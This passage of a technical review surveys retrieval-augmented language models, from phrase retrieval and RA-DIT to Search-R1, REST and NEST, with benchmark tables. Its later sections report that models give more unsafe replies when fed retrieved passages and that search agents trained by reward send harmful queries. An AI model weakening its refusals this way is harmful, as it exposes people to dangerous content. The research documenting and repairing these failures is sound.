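Adding up paths is enough to score a finished text, but training the model to write also requires a target phrase at each point. For a first guess at these targets, the researchers used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to mark groups of words that form a unit, such as "a powerful message". They kept units of two to ten words and dropped very common and very rare ones. Very common phrases such as "as well as" carry little meaning and take up a lot of space. In Wikipedia, removing the most frequent 1% of phrases halved the number of entries.

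Where a phrase occurred in many documents, they chose the copy whose context was most similar to the training text. They then used the partly trained model to revise these choices, which they call self-reinforcement. For each prefix, the model retrieves its 128 highest-scoring candidates. If any match the real continuation, the highest-scoring match becomes the new target.

In their example, the prefix is "Go right for the top when you" and the real text continues "want to make things happen". The grammar-based target might be "want", but the whole continuation becomes the target if the model scores it higher. The method only changes how the model divides the original text into pieces, and never rewards a phrase that departs from that text.

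Training then raises the score of the target phrase compared with other phrases. With h for the prefix vector, e(s) for the vector of the target and e(t) for the vector of a wrong phrase, the loss should be

loss = − log [ exp(h · e(s)) / ( exp(h · e(s)) + Σ exp(h · e(t)) ) ], with the sum running over the wrong phrases.

The formula printed in the paper omits the negative logarithm. This must be a misprint, because minimising the printed formula would make the correct phrase less likely. If the target scores 3 and two wrong phrases score 2 and 1, the fraction is 0.67 and the correct loss, its negative logarithm, is 0.41. Training should push the fraction towards 1 and the loss towards 0. Lan and colleagues include the logarithm.

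The wrong phrases used in training come from other examples in the same batch and from the 128 phrases the model ranks highest, which are harder to tell from the target. Training excludes phrases that also match the start of the real continuation, since these would be acceptable choices. It also includes the usual next-token loss so that the model keeps its ability to generate single tokens.

### How well phrase retrieval worked

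Cao and colleagues compared their model with GPT-2, both as released and after fine-tuning, and with other retrieval systems. For multiple-choice questions, each system picked the answer it gave the highest probability. For MAUVE, each system continued passages from a general text collection. All figures are percentages.

| System | OpenbookQA | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
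| GPT-2 as released | 22.67 | 30.27 | 24.52 | 69.68 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned | 23.47 | 29.73 | 23.92 | 42.61 |
| kNN-LM | 22.93 | 30.27 | 24.82 | 13.07 |
| RETRO | 26.13 | 27.53 | 22.21 | 62.39 |
| CoG | 35.47 | 34.11 | 27.24 | 52.27 |
| Phrase table (Cao and colleagues) | 36.27 | 34.27 | 28.27 | 81.58 |

On OpenbookQA, the phrase model scored 36.27%, compared with 23.47% for the fine-tuned GPT-2. The gain is large, but each question has four options, so the fine-tuned GPT-2 did no better than guessing. The phrase model led CoG by 0.8 points, or at most four of the test's 500 questions. On American medical exam questions, which also have four options, it scored 25.69%, barely above chance.

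The improvement on the questions seems to come from copying. When the researchers allowed only single tokens, accuracy on OpenbookQA fell back to 23.73%. For one medical question about a withdrawn teenager, the model retrieved "Schizoid personality disorder" from a passage describing the same symptoms, which raised the probability of the correct option.

However, the researchers had removed questions whose answers were all single words, so the test favoured a model that retrieves phrases. The scoring may also have helped this model, because a token-by-token model multiplies many probabilities for a long answer, whereas a phrase model can reach the same answer in one step.

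Adding the phrases that the researchers had filtered out tripled the size of the table. Without further training, the larger table raised the TruthfulQA score to 39.59% but lowered the ARC-Challenge score to 27.14%. Changing the table can therefore change what the model gets right, but a larger table isn't always better.

The headline result for writing, a rise in MAUVE from 42.61 to 81.58, uses a weak baseline, a fine-tuned GPT-2 that scored lower than the released model. The released GPT-2 scored 69.68, so the improvement over it is 12 points rather than 39. About 27% of the fine-tuned model's outputs included "References" or "External Links", as Wikipedia articles do near the end, and without those outputs it scored 60.23. People who rated 100 examples on a scale of 1 to 4 also gave the phrase model higher scores than the released GPT-2 for coherence (2.70 against 2.33) and informativeness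 (2.67 against 2.35), but saw little difference in fluency and grammar.

Self-reinforcement was essential for writing. MAUVE was only 7.86 without it, 64.49 after one round and 81.58 after two. It made almost no difference on the multiple-choice questions. This makes sense because answering those questions only requires summing over all paths, while writing requires choosing one. A wrong phrase also does more damage than a wrong token because it adds several unsuitable words at once.

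Copying itself probably does not explain the better MAUVE score. Cao and colleagues report that their model still wrote high-quality text when it used no phrases, although the text was less factual. Training with phrases may therefore have improved the model's choice of single tokens as well. The model was also fairly fast, taking 1.29 times as long as GPT-2, compared with 4.40 times for CoG and 6.29 times for kNN-LM.

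### Research from 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems keep kNN-LM's predictions but remove the search. *Memory Decoder* (2025) and *MLP Memory* train a small network to imitate the probabilities a kNN datastore would produce. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) explains that the datastore is needed only during this training. Afterwards, the system mixes the small network's prediction with the main model's. This saves storage and time, but it puts the knowledge back into weights, so nobody can delete a fact by removing an entry.

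Other systems copy from text already in the model's context. *CoCoLex* (2025) does this for legal writing. It uses stored hidden states, much as kNN-LM does, and adjusts the weight of copying according to the model's confidence. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) built copying into training from the start. They added a small output component that points to earlier positions in the text and copies the tokens there. Their method again mixes two distributions, but the model sets a new weight for each token and can reduce it almost to zero when there is nothing useful to copy.

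This learned copying improved models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It still helped after instruction tuning on the Tülu 3 data. The standard 1.7-billion-parameter model satisfied 43.0% of the constraints in IFEval with the copying component and 41.2% without it, and scored 33.1% on GSM8K with it and 28.9% without. Ordinary instruction data was enough because the model copies one token at a time, so each reply is still a single sequence of tokens. Godey and Artzi leave copying longer spans, or copying from an outside collection, to future work. Longer spans would bring back the problem of multiple generation paths.

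They also tuned their models on HotpotQA with the documents hidden from the main network and available only to the copying component. With five irrelevant documents mixed in, the models kept 90–97% of the accuracy they had when they could read everything. kNN-LM showed no gain on the same kind of question in tests by Geng and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because these models had been trained on the task and the documents they needed were always provided. But the result suggests that training a model to decide when and what to copy can overcome some of the weaknesses of a datastore added after training.

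A very small experiment raises doubt about whether the datastore can be changed freely. In *Kathleen Writes*, Fountzoulas (2026) inserted phrases into a 3-million-parameter model's writing and measured how far the statistics of the text were from those of human writing, which scores 1.0. Phrases from the model's own training text improved the score from about 1.5 to 1.18, while the same quantity of phrases from another collection left it at 1.46. CoG and the model by Cao and colleagues benefited from new collections, so the limit may apply only to tiny models.

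Most of this research still uses small base models. Liu and Kim's 2026 paper used versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. CoG and the phrase-table model also started from GPT-2. Methods such as NEST and chunk-distilled generation let existing models copy several words at a time, but they don't train a generator around a phrase table.

Results from small models may overstate how much retrieval would help a strong one. Xu and colleagues found that kNN-LM helped less capable models more. Published results on Wikipedia text show the same pattern. A datastore cut perplexity by 14% for the 247-million-parameter model of 2019, by 8% for Llama 2 7B and by 4% for Llama 3 8B. The datastores and measurement methods differed, so differences in model ability may not explain all of the decline in benefit.

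## Does alignment carry over when a model reads retrieved text?

Most of the benefit of alignment carries over when an aligned model's prompt includes retrieved passages. When the prompt contains no worked examples, instruction-tuned models usually answer questions from passages better than base models do. But ordinary instruction tuning doesn't reliably teach a model when to favor a passage over what it learned in training. Some models also refuse harmful requests less often when given passages.

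### Instruction tuning with passages in the prompt

*RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added retrieval to an already pretrained base model, Llama 65B, in two separate rounds of tuning. The first trained the language model to use retrieved passages, and the second trained the retriever, the model that finds them.

Their retriever consists of two networks, one that turns the prompt into a vector and one that does the same for each chunk of text in the datastore. The datastore held 399 million chunks of up to 200 words from Wikipedia and web pages. The score s(x, c) of chunk c for prompt x is the dot product of the two vectors.

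The system takes the highest-scoring chunks, but it doesn't put them all into one prompt. It makes a copy of the prompt for each chunk, places the chunk at the front, and runs the language model on every copy. It then mixes the predictions:

p(y | x) = Σ p_LM(y | c, x) · p_R(c | x), with the sum running over the retrieved chunks

p_R(c | x) = exp(s(x, c)) / Σ exp(s(x, c′))

Suppose a user asks who directed a film and the search returns two chunks, with scores of 2 and 1. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 after reading the first chunk and 0.3 after reading the second, its probability in the mixture is 0.74. All the distributions in this mixture come from the language model, so tuning that model affects every part of it, whereas kNN-LM takes one of its distributions from the datastore.

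For the first round, Lin and colleagues used 20 datasets of dialogue, question answering, reading comprehension, summaries and step-by-step reasoning. For most question-answering examples, they retrieved several chunks of text and made each one into a separate training example with the same correct reply. Some chunks were irrelevant, so the model was also trained to give the right answer despite an unhelpful passage. One dataset included questions that couldn't be answered from the passage, with "I don't know" as the correct reply.

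To isolate the effect of the passages, they also tuned Llama on the same tasks without them. The table gives average scores on six knowledge-heavy tasks, all with the original retriever.

| Prompt | Base model | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no passages | 16.6 | 24.9 | 29.0 |
| No examples, ten passages | 44.3 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| Five examples, no passages | 46.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
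| Five examples, ten passages | 56.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 |

Ordinary instruction tuning carried over to retrieved text, raising scores by 3.5 points when the prompt had no examples. The reading and summarising tasks in the tuning data helped somewhat, since they also supply a text to work from. Training with retrieved passages added another 3.2 points. With five examples in the prompt, the base model did slightly better than either tuned model. FLAN's base model had also caught up with its tuned version on trivia questions once it had examples, so instruction tuning seems to help mainly when the prompt has no examples, whether or not the model reads passages.

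### Tuning the retriever towards useful passages

A retriever normally looks for text that resembles the query, and such text may not help to answer it. Lin and colleagues therefore let the language model judge how useful each chunk is. They put the chunk in the prompt and measured the probability of the correct reply y:

target(c | x, y) = exp(p_LM(y | c, x) / τ) / Σ exp(p_LM(y | c′, x) / τ)

The number τ controls how strongly the target favours the best chunk. If the correct reply has a probability of 0.5 with one chunk and 0.3 with another, and τ is 0.1, the targets are 0.88 and 0.12. Training then moves the retriever's own chunk weights, p_R, towards these targets by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

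The researchers trained only the network that reads the prompt, because training both networks made the results worse. This also let them keep the stored vectors for all 399 million chunks. The best training mix was 95% ordinary text and 5% instruction data. A retriever trained this way finds more helpful passages, but it hasn't learned to follow instructions about what to look for.

With five examples in the prompt, tuning the language model alone raised the average score over ten tasks by 0.1 points, from 53.8 to 53.9. Tuning the retriever alone raised the average over nine of those tasks by 0.6 points, and tuning both raised the average over all ten by 0.8 points. Most of the improvement in this setting therefore seems to come from retrieving better passages.

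The gains were larger without examples. On the final tests, again an average over ten tasks, the scores were:

| System | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B alone | 22.8 | 45.0 |
| Llama 65B with the untuned retriever | 43.1 | 52.7 |
| RA-DIT 65B | 50.5 | 55.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 8.9% without examples is relative, from an average of 45.1 to 49.1 on four of the tasks. RA-DIT also beat the base model on seven of eight commonsense tests without any retrieval, so learning to use passages hadn't made it dependent on them. All of these tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show how well RA-DIT follows other kinds of instructions, such as a request for a letter in a certain tone.

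### Passages that enter through attention layers

RETRO feeds retrieved text into the middle of the network, which makes alignment less straightforward. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) built a version with 48 billion parameters in *InstructRetro*. The model uses the last 64 tokens to find two similar chunks of text among 19 billion. A small encoder processes these chunks, and extra attention layers let the main network use them to generate the next 64 tokens.

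The researchers built this model from an existing one with 43 billion parameters. They added the encoder and attention layers, then continued next-token training on 100 billion tokens with retrieval. For comparison, they trained the original model on the same tokens without retrieval. The RETRO version predicted text about as well as ordinary models four times its size.

The 128,000 instruction-tuning examples came without suitable retrieved passages, and the researchers expected a search of the pretraining text to return mostly noise. They therefore used a switch to bypass the encoder and the extra attention layers during instruction tuning, so only the main network learned to follow instructions.

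They then tested the tuned model with and without the encoder. In both cases the model also had relevant text in its prompt, as did the comparison model, which had received the same instruction tuning.

| Test | Comparison model | Encoder removed | Encoder on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 70.7 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
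| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| Questions about IT documentation | 31.4 | 34.1 | 34.1 |

Removing the encoder did not hurt the model's performance. Across eight short-answer tests, the model beat the comparison model by a relative 7% without the encoder and 6% with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with retrieval improved the main network's use of any text in its context, including text in the prompt.

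This shows that developers can align a retrieval-trained model in the ordinary way and keep the benefit of the earlier training. It remains unclear whether an aligned model can rely on passages that arrive only through the attention layers, because the encoder could add little when the prompt already contained the relevant text, and the model was never trained to follow instructions with the encoder on.

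An earlier experiment with a smaller model had a similar result. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), instruction tuning raised the score on Natural Questions from 24.4 to 29.8 for an ordinary model with retrieval and by almost the same amount, from 25.9 to 31.2, for a RETRO model. Before tuning, scores on these questions eventually stopped improving as the models grew larger when the prompt had no examples. Wang and colleagues think that poor instruction following hid how well both kinds of model could use retrieved text.

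### When base models answer more accurately

The comparison between base and tuned models can also come out the other way. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, gave four models and their tuned versions the same questions, with one to ten Wikipedia passages. The prompt told the model to extract the answer from the passages, or to write "NO-RES" if none contained it. The researchers ran the tuned models both with their chat templates and without. On average, the base models were 20% more accurate. These are the percentages of correct answers on TriviaQA with ten passages:

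| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.9 | 49.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1 | 58.6 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.9 | 60.6 | 58.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 48.2 | 39.3 | – |

The only exception was Mistral on Natural Questions, where the tuned version without the template led by 2.5 points.

Some of this gap comes from the limits on answer length. The models could write at most 50 tokens for TriviaQA and 15 for Natural Questions, and the tuned models tended to be wordy, especially with their templates. An opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses up much of a 15-token limit. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 with its template never scored above 3.4%, which can hardly reflect its ability to read the retrieved text.

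The length limit doesn't fully explain the base models' lead. They also led in a second experiment, in which Cuconasu and colleagues asked for a supporting quotation along with the answer, showed the models one worked example, and allowed 200 tokens. With ten passages, for instance, the base Llama 3 scored 68.0% on TriviaQA, while its tuned version without the template scored 56.5%.

The base models also gained from ignoring the instruction to write "NO-RES" when the passages didn't contain the answer. They often gave the correct answer from memory instead, and the scoring counted this as a success. With a single passage, the tuned Llama 2 wrote "NO-RES" in 30% of the cases where the answer was missing, while the base model seldom did. Removing this instruction helped the tuned models slightly, but the base models still scored higher.

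Differences in scoring may explain part of the conflict with RA-DIT. Cuconasu and colleagues accepted any response that contained the right answer, so a base model could keep generating text after the answer without losing credit. On Natural Questions, Lin and colleagues required the whole response to match the right answer, which is probably one reason their base Llama scored only 5.2% on that dataset without examples or passages.

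The better measure depends on how the reply will be used. A program that searches a response for a name may work well with a base model. Someone who needs to know when the passages don't contain the answer is better off with a tuned model, although 30% is still a poor rate. The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters and ran at reduced numerical precision, so the gap may be a different size in larger models.

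### Reliance on the context rises and then falls

A model may answer correctly from memory without using the passage it is given, so Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models on text that contradicts what they had learned. They altered the biographies of 500 real people and wrote 400 questions about invented world events. They also gave models instructions that go against a famous phrase, such as to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

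Researchers tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets and measured how often the models followed the supplied text during training. On one dataset, Llama 2's rate rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The model's scores on standard tests kept rising long after the peak, so developers watching only those scores would have missed the decline.

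The mix of training examples seems to be the cause. For example, one passage might say that Emmy loved playing the violin and another that Einstein did, each with a question about which instrument the person played. The model needs the passage to answer the question about Emmy, but it may be able to answer the one about Einstein from memory. Early in training, the loss is highest on examples like Emmy's, so the model learns to use the passage. Once it does, examples like Einstein's make up more of the remaining loss, and the model can reduce that loss further by relying on memory.

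Goyal and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. Reliance on the text still fell when they removed training facts that overlapped with the test, and when they kept only training examples that came with a text. Prompting the model to prefer the text didn't prevent the decline either. Adding training examples with altered facts helped, but only on tasks similar to those examples. According to the *Context-Parametric Inversion* project page, training only the weights that control attention helped on some tasks but could lower scores on standard tests.

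Llama 2 finished slightly above where it started, so tuning undid most of the improvement it had produced. Whether the decline matters depends on whether the retrieved text or the model's memory is right. A model that ignores a false biography is behaving sensibly. But Lewis and colleagues could update their system's answers about political leaders just by changing its copy of Wikipedia, and a model that relies on memory would keep naming the former leaders.

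The chat template can have a similar effect. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight models they tested made more errors after tuning. The tuned models' accuracy recovered without the template. The tuned Llama 2 13B, for example, found 92.1% of the key words with its template and 95.8% without it.

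With the template in place, the models attended less to the user's text and more to their own reply. When the researchers manually raised attention to the user's text, Llama 2 13B improved to 93.8%, but its score on a harder reading test fell slightly. To prevent the problem during tuning, they measured which training examples depended on the supplied text and added a special marker to those instructions. Adding the same marker when using the model made it attend more to the text, with little change in its general ability to follow instructions.

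Developers can also change the tuning data. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with supplied text relied more on such text and less on their own knowledge. However, in *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning the chat model Vicuna 7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to that text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Its replies also became shorter, but scores dropped considerably even among replies of similar length.

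### False and distracting text in newer models

Experiments suggest that the way a false claim is presented strongly affects whether a model goes along with it. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three base models and their tuned versions false claims both as a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," and as a short passage that also said Messi had been drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model went along with the false claim.

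| Model | Single sentence, base | Single sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false sentence, but it did little to stop them from accepting the same claim in a coherent passage. Retrieved text is usually more like a coherent passage than a bare sentence, so a tuned model will probably use most of what it retrieves. This helps when the datastore is more up to date than the model's weights, but hurts when the datastore is wrong.

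Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that determine whether the model answers from the prompt or from its memory. Mostly the same heads mattered before and after tuning, but their influence had shifted towards memory. Chen and colleagues had found something similar for sycophancy, where tuning mainly strengthened heads that already carried the user's opinion in the base model.

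Other recent results also mostly show that tuning reduces the influence of misleading text without eliminating it. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), added context lowered three base models' scores on a test of factual relations by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, and their tuned versions' scores by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that base models generally followed contradictory text at least as often as tuned ones. An exception was Qwen3 8B, whose tuned version agreed with such text 18.1% more.

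When there is only one source, models usually follow it. Four of the five models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) did so 94% to 100% of the time, regardless of their confidence in the answer they had learned.

All these experiments used planted false or distracting text. They don't repeat the comparison by Cuconasu and colleagues, which measured accuracy with ordinary search results, so they don't show whether base models from 2025 or 2026 would still be more accurate in that setting.

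### Training a model to search as it reasons

The systems described so far search once, using the prompt, and the model uses whatever comes back. Developers now also train models to decide when to search and what to search for. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *Search-R1*.

The model starts by reasoning about the question. If it needs information, it writes a query between two special markers. The system pauses the model, runs the search, pastes the results into the text between another pair of markers, and lets the model continue. A question about the birthplace of a film's director might take one search for the director's name and a second for the birthplace. The process ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

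The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The training objective is the same as in RLHF, except that the replies now include search results. The loss leaves out the retrieved tokens, as in *Marco DeepResearch*, and here the drift penalty also leaves them out. Both PPO and GRPO work with this setup.

Across seven question-answering datasets, Search-R1 outperformed various retrieval methods by a relative 41% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter one. *ReSearch* (2025) uses GRPO similarly and also gives the model no worked examples of reasoning to copy.

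In principle, this training can start from a base model or an aligned one. Reinforcement learning can only reward useful searches if the model already makes some. Since Search-R1 explains the search format in a plain instruction, an aligned model should start making useful searches sooner. But both kinds of model earn the same reward for a correct answer, so a base model may catch up with enough training. The starting point should matter more for behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as admitting that the answer is unknown or refusing a harmful request.

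A model rewarded only for correct answers has no reason to admit ignorance, since "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) observes that search agents are still mostly trained this way. It proposes adding a reward for abstaining that depends on an estimate of whether the model could have answered, plus an incentive to keep trying so that the model doesn't give up on every question.

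*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests changing the search tool instead of the model, so that the tool declines and explains why when it fails to find an answer. With Qwen3 8B and 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, this change raised the rate of abstaining on unanswerable questions by 243% and cut made-up answers by 84%. Accuracy on answerable questions didn't change.

The same tool had little effect on Search-R1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which all answered from memory. Training for search therefore can't be the only reason a model disregards such a message. For the two larger Claude models, the paper recommends putting the instruction to abstain in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, rather than in the search result. A model that gives less weight to instructions in search results isn't necessarily badly aligned, since strangers write much of the text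 a search returns.

### Refusing harmful requests

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests in conversations that contain no retrieved text. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models still refuse when given retrieved text. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five Wikipedia passages, and used another model to judge the replies.

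With retrieval, eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe replies. The rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful passages explain only a small part of this increase, because about 95% of the retrieved sets contained none. The table counts only questions whose retrieved passages were safe.

| Model | Unsafe replies without retrieval | Unsafe replies with safe passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
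| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |

An and colleagues suspect that the models favoured helpfulness over safety because summarising documents differs too much from the conversations in safety training. Some models also added harmful information learned in training, although the prompt told them to use only the retrieved passages. Cleaning up the datastore is therefore unlikely to be enough.

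Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided this failure, and models that were safer without retrieval mostly remained safer with it. Gemma 7B gave slightly fewer unsafe replies with safe passages than without retrieval, but it also declined to answer 22% of harmless questions, so it may have been poor at using passages rather than safer. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Researchers have since built a dedicated test for this problem, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026).

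Models that run their own searches can do harm through their queries as well as their final replies. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained aligned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to search, using ordinary factual questions. In normal use, the refusals carried over, with average refusal scores within one point of the original models'. The Qwen model often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example one about the legal consequences, but the Llama model still sent harmful queries in 57% of cases when it searched the web.

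The refusals were also fragile. Under conditions designed to test them, the search queries were up to 69.6% less safe than those of the original aligned models. This held for both model families, all sizes, and both PPO and GRPO. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward, which favours queries that closely match the request because they tend to find the answer. Query safety fell during training while accuracy rose.

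They largely repaired this during the same training. They identified a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to harmful queries, and lowered the reward when a query moved in that direction. Within 200 training steps, the queries were as safe as those of the original aligned models, and accuracy on the factual questions did not drop. The method needed no additional data and only 0.3% more computing time.

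## Can copying from a datastore be added to an already aligned model?

Developers can add a copying component to an aligned model without retraining it, and in published tests this has improved factual accuracy or speed. When an aligned model only reads retrieved passages, its tuned weights still determine every word, but with a copying component, the stored text partly determines the output. It is much less clear whether the combined system follows instructions and refuses harmful requests as well as the model did alone. That depends a lot on whether the aligned model can reject the retrieved words.

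### Drafts that the aligned model checks

*REST* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a datastore only to make a model faster. Generating a token normally takes a full pass through the network, and each pass requires loading billions of weights from memory. But a single pass can check several proposed tokens. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model therefore drafts the next few tokens for the large model to check. REST gets these drafts by searching the datastore instead of running a small model.

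The system takes the last 16 tokens of the text so far and looks for an exact match in the datastore. If there is none, it tries the last 15 tokens, then 14, until it finds one. It collects up to ten tokens that follow each match and keeps the most frequent continuations, up to 64 draft tokens in all. The large model processes these drafts in one pass and picks its own token at each position, as it would without a datastore. The system keeps the draft tokens that come before the first disagreement with the model's picks.

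Suppose a model is explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old and has written "People went to the moon in a". The datastore supplies "crewed spacecraft" as a draft of the next words, but the model picks "big". The system discards the draft and writes "big", so a bad draft wastes a little time but can't change the reply.

He and colleagues tested REST on Vicuna, a chat model, with a datastore of about 774,000 ChatGPT conversations. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, REST made Vicuna 1.62 to 1.77 times as fast, compared with 1.26 to 1.49 times for speculative decoding with the best small model they tried. For a model that writes code, the speed-up rose from 1.83 to 2.36 times as the datastore grew from 0.9 to 27 GB. Later methods seem to have overtaken REST, since *RASD* (2025) describes it as easy to use but less effective than methods with a draft model. Exact matching can't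 supply text that depends on the conversation, such as a user's own variable names in a program.

He and colleagues measured only speed, which is reasonable because their method does not change the model's replies.

### How NEST copies spans

*Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces NEST, a method that lets stored text change what a model writes. NEST builds on kNN-LM, which mixes the model's next-token probabilities with probabilities computed from a datastore. The paper applies NEST to Llama-2-Chat, the aligned version of Llama 2, without any additional training.

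NEST first searches 33 million Wikipedia passages with a keyword index and a vector index, and keeps the best 40. The chat model then reads these passages, and the system turns them into a small kNN datastore used only for that request. The two permanent indexes take up only about 12 GB, and the passage search keeps out tokens from irrelevant articles whose contexts look similar.

As the model writes, the system retrieves the 1,024 closest stored states, as kNN-LM would. But kNN-LM gives the datastore a fixed weight, while NEST sets a new one at every step, according to how clearly the best match stands out:

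weight of the chat model = σ( (d_near / d_far − 0.3) / 0.1 )

Here d_near and d_far are the squared distances to the closest and the farthest of the retrieved states, and σ is the logistic function. The datastore gets the rest of the weight. If d_near/d_far is 0.5, the chat model has a weight of 0.88 and the datastore 0.12. If the ratio is 0.2, the best match stands out more, and the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The ratio can't be negative, so the chat model keeps a weight of at least 0.05, but the datastore can still get up to 0.95.

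The system then picks the most likely token in the mixture. If the chat model has more than half the weight, the system writes only that token. Otherwise, it finds the token in the best-matching passage and proposes a span of up to 64 tokens starting there.

Finally, NEST decides how much of the span to keep. For each copied token, it compares the token's probability in the mixture with that of the most likely token at the same position:

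P(accept) = min( 1, p_mix(copied token) / (γ · p_mix(most likely token)) )

A smaller γ makes the test more lenient. For the 70-billion-parameter model, γ was 0.05. In the moon-landing example, suppose the mixture gives "big" a probability of 0.60 after "in a", and the copied span continues with "crewed", which has a probability of 0.02. The value for "crewed" is then 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.60), or 0.67. Li, Chen and colleagues had the system always choose the most likely option instead of sampling, and in that setting a token passes if its value is above 0.5. The system therefore writes "crewed", although "big" was 30 times as likely. If "crewed" had a probability of 0.01, its value would be 0.33, and the system would drop it and the rest of the span and write "big".

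Although NEST is named after speculative decoding, it does not keep the ordinary method's guarantee that the output follows the original model's distribution. It tests copied tokens against a mixture that already includes the datastore, and with γ at 0.05 it accepts any token at least one fortieth as likely as the most likely one.

### Facts, speed and sources with NEST

The table shows results for Llama-2-Chat 70B. None of the prompts contained worked examples.

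| System | Biographies (FActScore) | Number of facts | Question answering, average | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 34.2 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 0.14 |
| With kNN-LM | 36.1 | 54.4 | 44.9 | 0.08 |
| With NEST | 41.6 | 56.2 | 45.2 | 0.17 |
| With passages in the prompt | 52.9 | 42.1 | 49.9 | −0.13 |
| With passages and NEST | 59.2 | 53.8 | 49.8 | −0.19 |

FActScore splits a biography into short claims and measures the share that a source supports. The version used here also penalizes short biographies. NEST raised the score by 7.4 points, while putting three passages in the prompt raised it by 18.7. NEST copied from Wikipedia, which is also the source used to check the claims, so copying from the right article is almost certain to score well.

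Combining NEST with passages in the prompt gave the best result only for the largest model. For the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, adding NEST slightly lowered the score, from 56.5 to 55.1 and from 59.1 to 58.4 respectively. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that the 70-billion-parameter model wrote shorter claims when it had passages in its prompt, which FActScore penalised. Part of the 6.3-point gain from adding NEST may therefore come from longer biographies.

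TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score in the table is the reply's similarity in wording to the closest true answer minus its similarity to the closest false one. Putting passages in the prompt made the score negative, while NEST raised it slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues think that passages about subjects like astrology and myths mislead a model when they are in its prompt, whereas NEST only adjusts the output. But NEST did not prevent the drop when the passages were also in the prompt.

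Their claim that output-level methods consistently beat the plain model on this test is too strong. kNN-LM made the largest model worse, and on a second measure of similarity, NEST and the plain model tied at 0.70.

To see which parts of NEST mattered, the researchers added them one at a time to kNN-LM, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The changing weight raised FActScore from 34.8 to 41.6. Copying spans did not improve the score, but rejecting unlikely parts of them, even with a lenient check, raised it to 46.8.

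NEST also made the 70-billion-parameter model 1.8 times as fast, compared with a research version not optimised for speed. Readers can trace the copied text to its source. Between 33% and 96% of tokens came from the collection, depending on the model, task and settings. The 7-billion-parameter model had the highest shares, above 90%, and its γ was one hundredth of the largest model's. At that level, the chat model mainly selects where to copy from and writes very little itself.

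Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that NEST can still produce false statements if either search goes wrong, and that it might work better with fine-tuning. They also doubt that NEST helps a model learn from examples in its prompt, because such examples rarely resemble anything in the collection. The same problem could affect instructions, such as a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Wikipedia has plenty of text about the landing but hardly any written for children that age, so the search may find the right topic in the wrong style.

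### Reusing phrases from the model's own replies

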